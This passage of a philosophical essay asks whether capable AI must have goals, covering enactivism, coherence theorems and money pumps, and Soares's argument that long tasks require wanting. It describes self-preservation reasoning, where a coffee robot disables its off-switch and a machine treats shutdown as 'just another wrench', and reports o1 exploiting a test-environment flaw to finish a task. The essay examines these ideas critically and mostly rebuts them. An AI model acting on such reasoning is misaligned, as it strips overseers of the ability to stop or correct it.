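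Neither of these differences shows by itself what a machine will be unable to do. The third comes closer to showing this, because general competence includes coping with unfamiliar and ill-defined problems. But the bacterium is an awkward example of this. Jaeger and colleagues describe its swimming as an "evolved automatism" with very little flexibility, and they note that outside the laboratory, food may not be plentiful where the sugar is most concentrated. *E. coli*'s response to sugar evolved by natural selection long before any bacterium alive today existed.

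One could therefore ask why a response fixed by selection belongs to the bacterium when a target fixed by training belongs to the programmer. Jaeger can reply that selection has no purposes, and that the bacterium keeps itself alive now, however it evolved. That is a reasonable answer about ownership, but it is no reason to expect the bacterium to cope better than a trained program with something new to both.

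### Is relevance realization beyond computation?

Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no algorithm can completely capture relevance realization, the process by which an organism comes to attend to what matters. If they are right, this limit applies to every digital computer, however powerful.

They rely first on the regress of rules. They extend it to heuristics, the rules of thumb that narrow a search, because a system must already know what is relevant to choose the right one. The regress defeats a system that settles every question of relevance with another rule, but an algorithm need not work that way. The reactions inside a bacterium follow chemical laws, and none of them involves a judgement about relevance, yet together they make the cell respond to sugar. Simple computations might likewise produce a sense of relevance that no single step contains.

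Jaeger and colleagues also argue that nobody can list in advance everything that might become relevant. They say that the relevant features have no common property and may be infinite in number, so they do not form a set that a program could search. No programmer could write such a list, but a finite procedure can deal with cases that nobody has listed. A short program can calculate any of π's infinitely many digits, and a finite grammar can generate sentences that no one has ever written. The relevant features of the world may not follow a single rule, as the digits of π do, and in that case no algorithm would get every case right. Organisms don't either, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that an organism chooses what is good enough rather than what is best.

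The most technical support comes from Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who tried to state mathematically what sets living things apart. In his model a cell's metabolism, *f*, turns raw materials, *A*, into products, *B*. The enzymes that carry out *f* wear out, so a repair process, Φ, uses the products to make *f* again. A third process, β, renews Φ:

- *f* turns *A* into *B*
- Φ turns *B* into *f*
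- β turns *f* into Φ

This seems to call for a fourth process to renew β, then a fifth to renew the fourth, and so on. Rosen showed that under certain conditions the products *B* can themselves act as β, so no further process is needed. Materials still come from outside, but the cell makes every component that produces anything inside it. Each process depends on the others, so their definitions are circular. Rosen argued that an algorithm can therefore approximate such a system but never capture it completely.

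Other researchers dispute this. A blogger's review of Jaeger and colleagues points to an extensive literature that represents Rosen's systems in several models of computation. Jaeger himself granted in 2023 that programs whose operations rewrite their own rules can reproduce the circular dynamics of autopoiesis. He and his co-authors maintain that such a program still does not capture everything a living cell could do or evolve into.

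The blogger also objects that their idea of computation is too narrow, and suggests that life is a "hypercomputational process", one that exceeds what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. If so, life could still be called computation, but this would be little help to someone building AI, because ordinary digital computers cannot exceed a Turing machine. The blogger and Jaeger would agree about that limit.

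Jaeger and colleagues also compare their claim to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They ask why we should expect to formalise the world completely if we can't do so even for mathematics. The comparison makes their view seem less strange but doesn't prove it, because Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs, not cells. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, note that nobody has proved undecidability in nature. The existing proofs concern mathematical models of physical systems, and all rely on some kind of infinity that may not exist in the physical world.

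Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands nonetheless take seriously the possibility that life and cognition go beyond algorithms. They separate the question of whether a system computes from the question of whether a computer can reproduce its behaviour. A Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, calculates nothing, although an engineer can model its behaviour with calculations. Similarly, Jaeger and colleagues may be right that a bacterium is not a computer, but a computer might still reproduce what the bacterium does.

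Jaeger and colleagues claim only that algorithms cannot capture relevance realization *completely*, and they allow that an algorithm may imitate it. Whether a machine could handle almost any problem depends on how good that imitation can get. An incomplete model can still be accurate, as when a weather forecast correctly predicts tomorrow's rain.

### Other materials, other sources of value

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by what it does rather than by what it consists of. On this view, pain is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to avoidance, and many functionalists infer that something without a human nervous system could have it. Enactivists usually present themselves as opponents of functionalism, but Gonçalves argues that enactivism based on autopoiesis is a radical, biological form of it.

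What enactivists say about life gives this reading some support. Jaeger writes that living and non-living matter differ in organisation, not in composition. If so, a system with the right organisation could in principle be made of something other than proteins and fats. The functionalist reply is strongest for artificial cells, or for machines that physically repair and rebuild themselves. It is weaker for software, because a simulated bacterium produces no molecules. A functionalist might say that it is enough for the simulation to produce its own simulated parts. Jaeger would answer that the computer running the simulation does not depend on it and would stay intact if the simulation stopped.

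Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose empowerment as a candidate for a source of value that an engineer could build. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what it will later sense. If the outcome of each action is certain and the agent can bring about *N* different later sensor readings, its empowerment is log₂ *N* bits. A simulated bacterium in open water that can reach eight distinguishable places has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it is stuck in a corner where it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. If it is dead, it can't affect what it senses, so its empowerment is zero.

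An agent that maximises empowerment will tend to avoid traps and death, though nobody has told it to seek sugar or survive. What counts as empowering depends on its body and surroundings. Guckelsberger and Salge call such a value function truly intrinsic, and argue that when the agent's existence is precarious, features of the world become relevant to its identity.

But an agent can gain influence in ways that make it less likely to survive. Suppose the simulated bacterium can stay in a narrow channel full of sugar or swim into open water where there is none. Open water offers more options over the next few seconds, so the bacterium will leave the food if it looks only that far ahead. It will stay if it looks far enough ahead to include its own starvation. An enactivist will add that a designer chose both the measure and how far ahead the agent looks. Empowerment is intrinsic in that it doesn't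 specify a task, but whether it gives the agent a concern of its own is debatable.

Kiverstein and colleagues consider a more ambitious piece of mathematics, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to the principle, a living thing persists by staying in the states that are probable for its kind. A fish is usually in water, so being on land is "surprising" for it, in the technical sense of being improbable. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can keep surprise low by keeping down a related quantity, free energy, which is never less than the surprise.

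The principle covers far too much. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam will come to swing in step, and the mathematics can describe each as inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore reserve agency for systems that choose between possible actions based on the free energy they expect each to produce. Their example is a simulated bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020. It balanced moving towards sugar against learning what its movements would do, and it reproduced at least some of the swimming of real bacteria. But its designers had built in its preference for rising sugar concentrations.

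Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that most models of this kind specify the possible actions beforehand, so the system doesn't have to solve much of the relevance problem itself. They also report an objection from Di Paolo and others that organisms don't simply return to their usual states. Organisms develop, learn skills and sometimes undergo metamorphosis, so their past changes what they can do next, whereas a system that settles back into a steady state loses the effects of its past. Kiverstein and colleagues think that models of systems that never fully settle could meet the objection, but they concede that, as far as they know, nobody has built such formal models. For now, the free energy principle is a possible way to describe a system with its own concern, but it doesn't explain how to build one.

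### No present machine or no possible machine?

In his 2023 paper, Jaeger sometimes says that current AI will not become an agent "any time soon" and sometimes that no purely algorithmic system can be one. The first claim is about the state of engineering, since language models don't rebuild the computers they run on and none of the methods in use when he wrote was based on autopoiesis. If concern requires precarious self-production, present-day chatbots lack concern, and that conclusion doesn't depend on Rosen's mathematics or on whether life is computable.

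The second statement covers all future software, so it needs more support. The non-computability argument might provide it, but that argument depends on a disputed conjecture and rules out only complete capture. Jaeger's point about embodiment is more promising. If a system must physically make itself to care, no improvement to a program will be enough while others make its hardware.

Both statements leave open whether a machine could care. Jaeger says that a program would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, which would take new kinds of computer and far more adaptable materials. He doubts that anyone will manage this soon, if at all. He also predicts that general intelligence, if people ever create it, will come from a biology laboratory. A cell that chemists assembled from scratch would be artificial, but it could swim towards sugar, repair itself and die, and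 it would then meet every condition that Jonas, Weber and Varela, and Di Paolo set.

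## Do coherence arguments show that capable systems have goals?

A software assistant has booked room A in a hotel for its owner, and the hotel charges $1 for each change of room. The assistant prefers room B to room A because B is quieter, room C to room B because C is bigger, and room A to room C because A has a view. It pays $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C, and $1 to swap C for A. It is back in room A and $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the hotel can charge it for the same three swaps tomorrow.

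A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will lose things it values if someone makes it the right offers. The best-known kind is the money pump. AI-risk theorists have used such arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like, without appealing to life or caring. They reason that a highly capable machine won't fall for money pumps, and that a machine nobody can exploit this way must act as if it had a single consistent set of goals.

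### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistent preferences would have to be like when outcomes are uncertain. They considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. They laid down four axioms:

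- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that both gambles give the same thing otherwise.

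Let *o*₁ to *o*ₙ be the possible outcomes. Lottery X gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, lottery Y gives them *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, and X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, makes the following true of every X and Y:

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*o*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *q*ᵢ*u*(*o*ᵢ)

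The number *u*(*o*ᵢ) is the utility of an outcome, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. Suppose the assistant's owner repairs its preferences, so that it ranks room A first, B second and C last. The utility of A can be set at 1 and that of C at 0. If the assistant is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, the utility of B is 0.7. An even chance of A or B then has an expected utility of 0.85, so the assistant will prefer a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C, which has an expected utility of 0.9.

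The assistant does not have to do any of this arithmetic. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the result as the classical coherence theorem and describes an agent that satisfies the axioms as behaving as if it were maximising expected utility. In this sense, any agent whose choices fit the formula is an expected utility maximiser, however those choices are produced.

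Money pumps are offered as a reason to obey the axioms. The assistant with circular preferences violates transitivity and loses $3. If it knew all three offers in advance, it could escape the pump by keeping room B, because it would foresee that a second swap leads to a third and back to room A. But philosophers have designed more elaborate sequences of offers that are meant to exploit agents with foresight too.

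Independence is less obvious than transitivity, and people often violate it. Many would take $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet would choose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four, so independence requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first to prefer it in the second.

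Suppose someone with these preferences enters a draw that gives her a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second round. A switch determines whether she receives $3,000 there or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and it is initially set to the $3,000. Before the draw she prefers the chance of $4,000, so she pays a cent to change the setting. If she reaches the second round, she prefers the certain $3,000 and pays another cent to change it back. Whether or not she reaches that round, she ends up with less money than if she had left the switch alone.

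### From lost money to a prediction about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2007 and 2008. He started with a machine that has goals and can examine and rewrite itself. If its preferences are inconsistent, it will waste resources it could have used to pursue those goals, so almost any goal gives it a reason to become more rational by making its preferences consistent. Omohundro argued that the machine would end up maximising expected utility and would then protect its utility function from change, because a later version with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones.

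Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument more general. He held that a family of theorems supports it, like "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". In his version, any machine good enough at getting what it wants will already look to us like an expected utility maximiser, even if it never set out to repair its preferences, because the machine could have spotted any way to exploit it that we could spot.

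With the step that risk theorists usually add at the end, the argument is:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.
4. A system that acts as if it maximised expected utility has goals.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI will have goals.

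A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Going round the circle of hotel rooms is dominated by staying in room A and keeping the $3. If the argument worked, it would support the entailment claim, because a system that keeps throwing away what it values would hardly be competent. Critics have challenged all three of the argument's premises.

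### Must an agent rank everything?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the opening premise. He went through the theorems that AI-risk theorists cite and did not find the premise in any of them.

| Result | Conclusion | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms fit the expected utility formula | Contains nothing about dominated strategies |
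| Savage | Much the same, but with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences | Contains nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose | Restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
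| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that preferences are complete. So do the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps. Thornley therefore asks why an advanced AI should have complete preferences.

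Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. This answers the view that completeness is trivial because an agent with two options has to do something, so it prefers an option if it reliably takes it and is indifferent if it sometimes takes each. Someone offered either of two pots containing ten dollar bills is indifferent, and an extra dollar in one pot will make her prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be unable to say which she prefers, and an extra dollar with the egg may not help. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness and so cannot be an expected utility maximiser. If the egg and the album had utilities, either one would be higher or the two would be equal, and if they were equal, she would prefer whichever came with an extra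 dollar.

People with preferential gaps can be money-pumped too. Suppose a woman owns the egg and $100. She prefers the egg with $100 to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of these. A dealer offers her the album for the egg and the $100, and she accepts. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she accepts again, so she has the egg back but has lost $100.

But her preferences didn't require her to accept either swap. To avoid a loss, she only has to follow Thornley's proposed rule of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she turned down earlier. After trading the egg with $100 for the album, she will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. She doesn't consider the album worse than what she started with, so she has lost nothing by her own standards.

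Thornley shows that the rule never forces her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. If the rule excluded the better of two remaining options, that option would be worse than something she had turned down, and by transitivity the other option would be worse still. She would have foreseen that everything left was worse than what she had, and would not have made the first trade.

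*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen developed this counter-argument more formally in 2023, with a rule for sequences of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. An agent following such a rule must take its past into account. For example, a woman who inherited the album might reasonably swap it for the egg, while the woman who gave up an egg and $100 for the album will refuse, even though both have the same two options.

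The rule does not complete her preferences, even though after the first trade she acts as though she preferred the album to the egg. Within that one sequence of trades, she looks like an expected utility maximiser. But she could also have declined the first trade and kept the egg and the $100. An expected utility maximiser could make either choice only if it were indifferent, and then an extra dollar would decide it. She would not be swayed by the extra dollar, so no single utility function fits what she would do across all these cases.

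Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that coherence theorems do exist, and offered a small one. Suppose an agent can always name the price, positive or negative, that it would pay to move from one state of the world to another. If nobody can exploit it for money through a series of trades, its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it excludes only circular preferences. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. He considered this the sort of assumption people often omit when they describe a theorem in ordinary language. The omission matters here because anyone who wants to show that advanced AI will be an expected utility maximiser has to show that its preferences will be complete.

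Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and that decision theory should be useful to people who have them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that developers assume complete preferences when they train AI to follow human values. They ask people which of two answers is better and don't allow the reply that the two are not comparable. The data then contain a preference for every pair, even if people had none, and a perfectly rational person may appear to be making mistakes.

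Thornley's point, though, weakens the entailment claim less than his title suggests. The woman with the egg has goals, since she wants the album, the egg and the money, and follows a rule that keeps her from wasting them. Thornley has shown that a capable agent need not rank everything on one scale, but this leaves open whether a capable system needs to want anything.

### Would an advanced AI avoid being exploited?

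The second premise, which the philosopher Adam Bales examined in 2023, is that advanced AI won't choose dominated strategies. He granted that developers will put great effort into making AI competent, and that being easy to exploit is a weakness. But he doubted that the effort would remove every such weakness, because removing them all would bring small benefits and large drawbacks.

An exploitable agent loses nothing unless somebody exploits it. To collect its $3, the hotel would have to know the assistant's preferences, control all three rooms and want to cheat a customer. Consistent preferences would also protect the assistant from only this one kind of cheating. In practice, people exploit each other with lies, threats and superior knowledge, and an expected utility maximiser that believed a false claim about room C would pay too much for it. An engineer with limited time might do better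 to teach the assistant to recognise fraud.

Complete consistency also takes a great deal of computation. If a decision depends on fifty yes-or-no facts, there are about a quadrillion combinations of them, and an agent that weighed each one would take far too long. It can group the combinations, but then it may overlook a difference that matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes the same view, and cites Bales for the claim that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have large drawbacks and limited benefits.

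Bales pointed out that successful organisations are often exploitable. Suppose three directors are choosing where to build a factory. One ranks Leeds above Cardiff above Derby, another ranks Cardiff above Derby above Leeds, and the third ranks Derby above Leeds above Cardiff. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to Cardiff, Cardiff to Derby and Derby to Leeds. Its preferences are circular, like the assistant's, so in theory someone could exploit them to take its money. Yet boards still vote by majority, and many of their companies survive fierce competition. Presumably such exploitation is rare, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

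He also pointed out that the argument for continuity, unlike those for the other axioms, is not strictly a money pump. A machine that would never accept any risk of a particular disaster for a small gain would pay a cent to remove a 10 per cent risk of it, and would pay the same to remove a risk of one in a billion. Some people would find the second payment foolish, but it does buy a slightly smaller risk. The machine suffers no guaranteed loss, so it can break this axiom without ever choosing a dominated strategy.

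Bales's objections don't rule out a weaker prediction, that developers and competitors will probably push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, at least where exploitation is common and damaging. How far they will push is unclear. A theorist who needs only an approximate maximiser could accept this prediction, but would then have to drop the word "must" from the entailment claim.

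### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Shah had raised a different objection in 2018. Even if a system acts as if it maximised expected utility, we can conclude that it has goals only if systems without goals never act this way, but Shah showed that everything acts this way.

For any system, his proof constructs a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of what the system does and 0 to every other possible history. The system therefore achieves the highest utility available, whatever it does. To cover choices the system never had to make, a utility function can assign 1 to the action the system would take after each possible history, and 0 to any other action. By this standard, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches at random is a perfect expected utility maximiser, because some utility function assigns the highest utility to exactly those twitches.

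The same trick works for the assistant that paid $3 to stay in room A. If it most wanted the history in which it moves from A to B to C and back while paying a dollar each time, nobody exploited it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the more ordinary example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airlines didn't exploit her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

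Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Therefore, maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Later writers have accepted the point. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utilities are assigned to whole histories, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that coherence alone reveals little about the goals an advanced AI would have.

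A defender of the argument can try to restrict utilities to final outcomes, so that the assistant cares about which room it holds and how much money is left, but not about how it got there. It then can't justify paying $3 to end up in room A, so the money pump works as intended, and the twitching robot no longer automatically counts as a maximiser. But the restriction assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. It also excludes some sensible agents, such as a chess player who wants to win without cheating.

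Fernandez thinks that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One possible connection is how well a utility function predicts behaviour. The twitching robot's function is as long as the list of its twitches, so nobody could write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. A chess program's function might be as short as "1 for a win, 0 for a loss", and someone who knew it could predict that the program will take an undefended queen in a new position. When a short utility function about outcomes predicts what a system does in new circumstances, the system is close to being goal-directed in Soares's sense, since it brings about the same result from many starting points. But none of the axioms requires a system to have such a utility function.

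Another defence is that nobody would build the twitching robot. Developers reward systems for results, and this training would soon remove any preference for going round in circles. This is probably true, and Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI. But if the defence succeeds, the machines have goals because of how people train them, and the theorem shows only how consistent those goals will be.

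### Grace on coherence as a pressure

Grace accepted Shah's logic but thought people drew too much from it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argued that coherence can matter without ruling out any kind of behaviour, as long as it makes some kinds more likely than others.

She also distinguished a system that looks coherent from one that is. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. They look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to settle their differences and drive off. Similarly, an observer can always invent a utility function that fits a twitching creature's behavior. But if the creature actually has conflicting preferences, and can notice and change them, it may stop twitching.

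Grace's more realistic case is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It accepts ordinary membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant has an internal preference for better memberships and another for saving money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, then it is wasting money by its own preferences and has a reason to reform, though one could also say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

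Grace expects this kind of reform to make a system more goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to come to prefer some intricate sequence of trades. A reformed system also undermines its own efforts less often, just as one driver gets farther than two who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. Grace presents these as hypotheses about what usually happens and does not prove them. They are plausible for systems that begin with ordinary preferences about balls or money.

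AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that must hold before the pressure towards consistency leads a system to reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must move it towards consistency, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. The hotel assistant might meet none of these conditions. Humans meet them to some degree, yet, as Grace points out, they still choose inconsistently between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. Researchers can measure whether language models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger.

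The pressure can also come from a system's makers. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your assistant buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The assistant may be consistent with its own preferences, but you have a reason to change it. Grace mentions this as a similar force that could act on systems with no preferences of their own. But this force would make them better at serving their owner's goals, and someone who hopes for a competent machine without goals would be happy with that.

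### Goals without coherence and coherence without goals

Grace concedes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences. This matters because the entailment claim is about such a creature. A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences, so it gives no reason to think that a generally competent machine with no goals is impossible. If a program does not prefer any room to any other, the hotel cannot make it worse off by the program's own standards.

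A route-finding program might report that one road between two towns takes 40 minutes, another 50 and a third an hour, and always recommend the fastest. Its recommendations are complete and transitive, and where traffic is uncertain it can average over the possible delays as the theorem requires. Yet it does nothing to get anyone to their destination. If a driver ignores the advice, the program doesn't try to persuade her, and it will help the next driver go the opposite way. Its answers are coherent because its designers gave it a consistent measure of travel time.

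Agents that have goals but lack coherence are even easier to find. The woman who paid twice to throw a switch wanted money throughout, and the board with circular preferences wanted its company to prosper. Nearly all people violate at least one of the axioms, yet they are our clearest examples of agents with goals. So coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for having goals.

Omohundro's original argument is easier to defend than the broader one that grew out of it, because he began with machines that already have goals and asked how they would change. He was right that a machine that has goals and can revise itself has some reason to stop wasting its resources. But if every capable machine has goals, something other than coherence must explain why. In his exchange with Thornley, Shah said that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI will be goal-directed, and that plausible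 arguments for this exist. Thornley agreed.

*Math for AI safety* also moves on from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training agents. Developers using it score a system's actions with a numerical reward. The paper warns that a trained system often doesn't pursue the objective the reward expresses, especially in circumstances unlike its training. It says that a theory for predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. The theorem can't provide such a theory because it takes the agent's preferences as given.

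An enactivist might suggest that a being has preferences because it has something to lose. Risk theorists usually trace preferences to the work people want machines to do. A route-finding program can plan a route for someone else to drive, but Soares thinks a machine could not complete a long engineering project without wanting, in his sense, to finish it.

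## Does success at long tasks require wanting an outcome?

Soares argued that a machine able to complete a long task despite setbacks would, for practical purposes, want the outcome. Suppose a town asks a machine to get a footbridge built over its river within a year. In March the steel supplier goes bankrupt, in June a flood carries off the scaffolding, and in September the council changes its safety rules. A machine that kept to a schedule written in January would continue ordering steel from the bankrupt supplier. To succeed, it must find other steel, replace the scaffolding and redesign the railings, and return to building the bridge after each interruption.

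The coherence arguments depend on how the machine ranks its options. This one starts from what long tasks require, so it could apply even to a machine with incomplete or circular preferences.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares used wanting "in the behaviorist sense", after the psychologists who described people and animals by what they do, without reference to inner states. Whether a system wants an outcome in this sense depends only on whether it keeps bringing that outcome about from different starting points and despite obstacles. He illustrated this with an example he credited to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, even if they had no idea how it worked inside.

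Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A river reaches the sea from many starting points, but its only response to a dam is to rise until it spills over. A chess program copes with more obstacles, since it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. But one commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the program does nothing if the opponent tips over the board or refuses to move its pieces for it. The commenter thought Soares must either accept that a machine can plan well without wanting, or count the program as wanting to win, in which case wanting in his sense is little help in predicting what a machine will do in the real world.

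Soares had already said that chess programs want things to some degree, so he could accept the first option. In his sense, a chess program wants checkmate but has no preferences about anything off the board. But almost anything can interfere with building a footbridge, including things the machine's builders didn't anticipate. A system that reliably gets bridges built has to overcome nearly every kind of obstacle, and the more kinds it can overcome, the better it fits Soares's definition.

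### The arithmetic of persistence

Small chances of failure add up over a long task. Suppose the bridge takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and the machine has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the failures are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose it notices every failure and retries the step once, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000. The chance of finishing rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

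| Steps | No retries | Notices half its failures and retries once | Notices every failure and retries once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 60% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 90% |

To notice that a step has failed, the machine must compare what happened with what was supposed to happen. To retry, it must act because the two differ, and stop once they match. Such a system brings about the same result despite interruptions, so it already meets Soares's definition in a small way. This is why he found the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological.

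So far, though, the machine only wants each step to succeed. A program that downloads a file and tries again when the connection drops steers towards getting the file, but not towards whatever the file is for. A hundred such programs could together complete a hundred-step task, provided somebody else had chosen the steps and they remained the right ones.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, a second order will fail too. The machine will have to find steel elsewhere or switch to timber, and it can't judge whether timber will do without considering what the steel was for. Bigger surprises force it to plan around more distant outcomes. If the council then moves the whole crossing upstream, for example, the machine has to consider what the bridge was for.

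A long task doesn't require wanting an outcome if nothing unexpected happens. A car factory can carry out thousands of steps in a fixed order because engineers have arranged things so that very little goes wrong. Raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.99 per cent improves the chance of finishing exactly as much as noticing every failure and retrying once. Soares's argument is therefore about long tasks in a world that "keeps throwing wrenches into one's plans". The entailment claim is also about such tasks, since general competence includes coping with unfamiliar problems.

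Soares also pointed to humans, who still look for a good meal after hunting their usual prey to extinction. He thought it was no accident that evolution gave people targets they keep returning to. The human example shows that wanting is one way to succeed at long tasks, and that evolution could produce it. It can't show that wanting is necessary, because engineers, generals and novelists all had wants before they began their long projects.

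Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They again set aside whether a machine feels anything, and argued that machines will come to behave as if they want things because wanting is an effective way to get things done. One of their examples is a test of o1, OpenAI's 2024 model. The model had to break into computers and retrieve secret files, but one target computer had failed to start because of a mistake in the set-up. o1 kept trying, found another weakness in the test system, and used it to start the target and retrieve the file.

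This kind of persistence improves results in the table, and it also shows how a system can get round an obstacle in a way its makers did not intend. But the testers had told o1 to retrieve that file, so the example doesn't show that o1 would have cared about the file in the next conversation, or that it was pursuing any outcome of its own.

### Staying switched on as a means

The town's machine pursues steel only for the bridge, so steel is one of its instrumental goals. Staying switched on can be another, since, as Russell says of his coffee robot, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

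Suppose the robot brings the coffee 90 per cent of the time if it stays on, and there is a one in five chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting the task, its chance rises to 90 per cent. A robot that judges the two options only by the chance of delivering the coffee will disable the switch. If disabling the switch took so long that the café closed, the robot would leave it alone. Once it had delivered the coffee, it would have no reason to stay on.

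The same reasoning applies to money, information and influence, which help with many tasks. But it assumes that the robot knows about the switch, can do something about it, and judges its options by coffee alone, which people rarely do. If the robot's goal is "coffee, unless someone tells me to stop", then disabling the switch gains it nothing in cases where someone would have used the switch to stop it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the related point in a later review of Soares's post that a machine might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people can, and that the second want might be strong enough to override the first whenever they conflict.

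Soares doubts that anyone yet knows how to give a machine such a target. He argued that to do well in training a system has to want something, but not necessarily what its trainers had in mind. Early humans wanted things such as good meals and the admiration of friends, which used to go together with having descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible, until the invention of contraception showed otherwise. Likewise, a machine that has become very good at getting past obstacles may turn out to be pursuing something nobody asked for. If its makers then try to shut it down, they become what Soares called "just another wrench", one more obstacle for it to get past.

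Soares admitted that he had given even less argument for this claim than for the first. It also doesn't follow from the first. Even if an AI must want something to succeed at long tasks, it need not want something its makers would dislike, and it could still obey an instruction to stop.

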